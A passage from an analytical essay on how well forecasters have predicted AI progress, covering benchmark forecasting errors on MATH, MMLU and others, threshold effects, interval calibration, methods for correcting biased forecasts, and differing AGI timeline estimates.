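Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who worked at Metaculus, examined all of its resolved AI questions and found that the crowd clearly beat naive baselines. But Prieto says they compared the crowd with chance, which is much easier to beat than a trend.

In Prieto's smaller set of questions, the crowd beat chance by 0.70 bits on average, which means it typically gave the true answer about 1.6 times (2^0.70) as much probability as an even spread would have. The average for all numerical questions on the site was 2.17 bits, or about 4.5 times as much. A Metaculus employee objected in a comment on *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that many of the AI questions had closed over a year before the answer was known, which is unusual for the site. That probably explains some of the difference.

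### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and any wrong step spoils the answer. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it solves 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3% of such problems. At 95% per step, it solves 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

| Accuracy per step | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 75% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 85% | 19.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
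| 95% | 59.9% |

Now suppose accuracy per step rises by five points every six months. A forecaster who has seen only the first two scores and extends a straight line through them will expect about 17% two years later. The actual score will be 60%, although accuracy per step rose at the same pace throughout.

This may explain part of the MATH error. If every problem in the test took ten steps, accuracy per step would only have to rise from about 77% to 93% for the score to go from 6.9% to 50.3%. That is still fast progress, but it looks much less like a departure from earlier progress.

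The model is crude. Real tests mix short and long problems, which makes the jump less sudden, and systems can sometimes correct their own mistakes. The calculation also leaves out Minerva's gain from voting among many attempts. The threshold effect is a weaker explanation for the miss on MMLU, where forecasts were still ten points too low, because many of its questions need only a fact or a short piece of reasoning.

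### A weak first score

Forecasters may also have given too much weight to the first score on a new test. MATH's creators were right that larger models alone wouldn't be enough, but in less than 18 months someone had combined a larger model with better methods. Few people had tried the test when the contest opened, so the 6.9% score was a poor guide to what existing methods could do. Hypermind's website displayed the current record beside each question, and one contestant suspected that this lowered less-informed forecasters' estimates.

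Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament made a similar mistake on tests with a longer history. The crowd expected the best score on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, to be 57.4 in June 2021, practically unchanged from when the question closed four months earlier. A paper published about a month after the question closed helped raise the record to 58.7, an ordinary gain compared with earlier years. Results were better than the forecasters' upper quartile on 15 of the tournament's 32 benchmark questions. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, that would be expected on about eight.

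A low first score doesn't always lead to underprediction, though. The AI Digest respondents who had seen o3 raise the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% guessed about ten points too high. They may have treated one large jump as the start of a trend.

### Computing power and spending

Larger training runs usually produce better models, so forecasters who underestimate growth in computing power will tend to underestimate progress. In the XPT, for example, superforecasters and experts predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. That range now looks far too low, since even $180 million is only about 0.6% of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, which was $30.4 billion.

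The experts started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the other participants. A commenter on the post suspected that superforecasters defer to one another too much. Deference seems to have moved the better-informed people in the wrong direction here, though it often works because a group's median usually beats a typical member's forecast.

There is also evidence against this explanation. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasters expected the largest training run by February 2023 to use 81% more computation than the largest one known by that date. They overestimated computing power while underestimating benchmark scores. The true record may have been higher, because GPT-4 came out a month later and OpenAI had not disclosed the scale of its training. Computing power was also not the main reason for the jump on MATH, since Minerva's size mattered less than its methods.

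### Intervals that were too narrow

A forecast can be good even if its median is far off, provided the forecaster gave reasonable probability to distant results. The 2021 contestants did not, and Hypermind's limit on the width of their distributions explains only part of this failure, mostly on MMLU.

Metaculus forecasters, like Hypermind's, set their intervals too narrow. About three in ten results in the Metaculus tournament fell outside the crowd's 80% interval, where a calibrated forecaster would expect two in ten. AI benchmark results often landed above the interval, and publication counts below it.

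By 2025 this problem had shrunk, at least for benchmarks. The AI Digest respondents' intervals were about the right width on most tests but too narrow on revenue, which suggests that people judged their uncertainty less well on questions with less past data.

### Effort, rewards and unpublished results

Carelessness may explain some of the misses. The 2016 survey was quick and didn't reward accuracy, and Steinhardt attributed part of the experts' success in 2022 to effort.

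However, low effort doesn't explain much of the record. Samotsvety's well-paid forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. Metaculus offered prizes in its tournament, but the tournament forecasts were less accurate than the site's average. The XPT participants worked for dozens of hours and still expected far too little spending on training runs. Prieto also found no relationship between how many people answered a question and how accurate the crowd was. Most questions had at least 25 forecasters, so adding more may have made little difference.

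Effort probably helps forecasters most when it leads them to relevant news. The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts considerably after taking Minerva into account.

Some results aren't public, though, because companies test models for months before release. At least one contestant knew GPT-4's MMLU score long before the public did. Forecasters without inside information can allow for this by assuming that the best system is some months ahead of the best published result. But secrecy can't explain errors of several years. The contestants' forecast for MATH was almost three years late, and no company is known to have had a system that could score 50% in 2021.

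### Four ways to respond

Someone making a new forecast could move every date earlier, correct some subjects and not others, widen the intervals, or leave the forecast alone.

The best reason to move every forecast date earlier is that the largest well-documented errors on AI were underpredictions, and forecasters kept making them after the surprises of 2022. In early 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was still "substantially underestimating" progress. It based this on GPT-5.2's early success on hard programming problems, and METR's time horizon measurements soon supported the same conclusion. Cotra has also argued that badly underestimating near-future progress could be very risky.

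That last argument supports preparing for early arrival, which a government or company can do without changing its probability estimate. Moving every date earlier would have made some good forecasts worse. Levermore found that bringing all the 2016 dates forward by a factor of 1.5 worsened the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29. The same change would also have worsened the forecasts for laundry and driverless cars. Prieto found no overall bias in the 69 tournament questions, and a 2021 review, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, found weak evidence that the site's users had expected too much progress.

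Correcting forecasts by subject makes sense because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing measures and the number of new papers, a statistically significant difference. The XPT participants underestimated AI and overestimated climate technology. A forecaster could therefore raise predictions for scores on screen-based tests and leave those for robots, public opinion and chip prices unchanged.

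The tournament is weaker evidence than it looks. Its 32 benchmark questions covered about a dozen tests, most of them at two or three dates, and its largest errors on computing came from the chip shortage. Errors also vary within a subject. In 2025 the median forecast was too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified, though both tests involve software.

**Widen the intervals.** This doesn't require knowing the direction of the next surprise. Suppose a forecaster gives each percentage point near 50% on a test a probability of only 0.01%. The forecaster could instead put 90% of the weight on the original forecast and spread the other 10% evenly from 0 to 100%. Each point near 50% then gets

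0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 0.11%,

or about 11 times as much. If the result is 50%, the forecaster's logarithmic score improves by about 3.4 bits. If the original forecast was fine, the loss is at most 0.15 bits (log₂ of 1 ÷ 0.9). The change therefore pays for itself if a surprise of this size happens more than once in about 24 questions.

Widening forecast intervals is probably the safest remedy for new tests, where threshold effects are likely and there is little past data. But it doesn't fix a biased median, and it isn't needed for intervals that already contain enough of the results.

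The argument for leaving current forecasts unadjusted is that forecasters may have already corrected themselves, in which case an adjustment would correct for the same error twice. The 2025 median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly exact, although some of that was luck. By 2023, Metaculus forecasters had become too optimistic about image models, giving a 90% chance to something that didn't happen. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel have also raised their ratings of AI's likely importance by 2040. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on the journalist Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

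In comments on his analysis, Prieto said he was 80% confident that Metaculus users had underestimated benchmark progress, but expected they had partly adjusted since. Metaculus responded by opening a question on whether its users would keep underestimating benchmarks. Anyone who wants to correct a crowd's forecasts today should first check whether its members have already seen the evidence for the correction.

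### How large a correction should be

Even a real bias is hard to measure from a few questions. If a forecaster was 10 points too low on one test, some of that error was probably bad luck that won't happen again. A common solution is to multiply the average past error by

n ÷ (n + k),

where n is the number of independent past errors and k is the number needed before the forecaster would apply half of their average. With few errors the fraction is close to zero, and with many it approaches one. The value of k should be high if errors vary widely from question to question and low if there was already good reason to expect a large, lasting bias.

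The four benchmarks in the 2025 survey with percentage scores provide an example. The results were 20 points above the median forecast on Cybench, 12.6 above on OSWorld, 0.7 above on FrontierMath and 7.1 below on SWE-bench Verified. The average underprediction was

(20 + 12.6 + 0.7 − 7.1) ÷ 4 ≈ 6.6 points.

These errors have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Suppose that, before seeing them, the forecaster thought a lasting bias would typically be about 6 points in either direction. Then k is (12 ÷ 6)² = 4, and four independent errors would give a correction of 6.6 × 4 ÷ 8 = 3.3 points.

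But the same models set several of the records, so the errors aren't independent. If any two have a correlation of 0.5, the four count as only 1.6 errors, and the correction becomes

6.6 × 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 4) ≈ 1.9 points.

A forecast of 60% would rise to about 62%. Applying the full average would raise it to almost 67%, mostly because of Cybench. The values of k and the correlation are guesses, but any reasonable values would give a modest correction. Older errors, such as those on MATH in 2021, deserve some weight too, though less than recent ones if the people forecasting have changed or learned from them.

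### General AI: 2050 or much sooner?

Corrections matter most for forecasts of general AI, where groups disagree by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in April and May 2026, the LEAP panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

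The definition requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks. Running the system can cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

People often quote 2050 as though it were the date by which experts think general AI is as likely as not. But it applies only if general AI arrives before 2100. Without that condition, the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and an overall chance of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5%. On a straight line between 2050 and 2065, that comes in about 2057. (This treats the panel's separate medians as one person's forecast, so it is only approximate.)

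| Forecasters | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | "First general AI system", including some robotics | 2033 |
| AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI replaces human software engineers at a leading AI company | Mid-2028 |

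Definitions explain some of the gap. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which gives the February figure for Metaculus, points out that Metaculus's test is too strict in requiring robotics and too lenient in not requiring work on long projects or new scientific insights. But the AI Digest milestone is harder than LEAP's because it includes physical work, and its median is still 20 years earlier, so most of that difference must come from who answered. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. They add that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts still fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings.

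Recent changes in the forecasts don't show which group is right. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the Metaculus dates for a 25% and a 50% chance both became two years later. That is a bigger shift than the passage of time alone would usually cause, but it is only a change of opinion, since the question hasn't resolved. Superforecasters have moved the other way. In the XPT of 2022, their median chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of general AI by 2050 was 20.5%. The LEAP figures imply a little over 40% by that year, though the question was worded differently and put to a different group.

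*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a US intelligence-sponsored tournament from 2011 to 2015 as evidence that tracking accuracy can identify unusually good forecasters. So far, giving more weight to people with good records hasn't helped resolve the long-range disagreement. In the XPT, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of existential risk. Likewise, AI Digest respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on benchmarks as those who expected them later.

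This makes sense if the two groups mostly disagree about what benchmarks mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that general AI is decades away. They differ over how much a high benchmark score tells us about work the benchmark doesn't test, so results on MATH, MMLU and FrontierMath can't show which of them is right.

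Questions about longer, messier work are more relevant. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters considered what evidence would change their minds about whether AI progress would triple in speed. Both groups said that models beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would be weak evidence, because many already expected it by 2027. By the end of 2025, models had done so on five of the seven tasks. Success at month-long, open-ended research projects would be stronger evidence. It would raise the median probability of such an acceleration to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters, so most would still consider it unlikely.

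METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a running measure of this. Going from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in spring 2026 to a working month of 167 hours takes

log₂(167 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 5.8 doublings.

That would happen in early 2028 at a doubling every 118 days, or in the second half of 2029 at METR's older rate of one every 207 days. If either trend continues, and METR or someone else can still measure it, evidence that both groups consider important will arrive about 20 years before the LEAP median. Success on METR's software tasks would still be weaker evidence than success on open-ended research, where nobody supplies a clear goal or an automatic check.

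Evidence from practical use is mixed. AI revenue grew faster in 2025 than even a group of unusually optimistic forecasters had predicted, which supports earlier dates. But maintainers rejected about half the bug fixes that passed SWE-bench's checks, which suggests that test scores overstate useful work.

The experts' early misses on programming problems and time horizons are a good reason to raise their next forecasts in those areas. But the misses amount to little more than one independent error, on a different sort of question, so they are a poor reason to bring the 2050 forecast forward by the same proportion. The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom judges that general AI exists by then. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the only five domain experts who answered gave it 9%.
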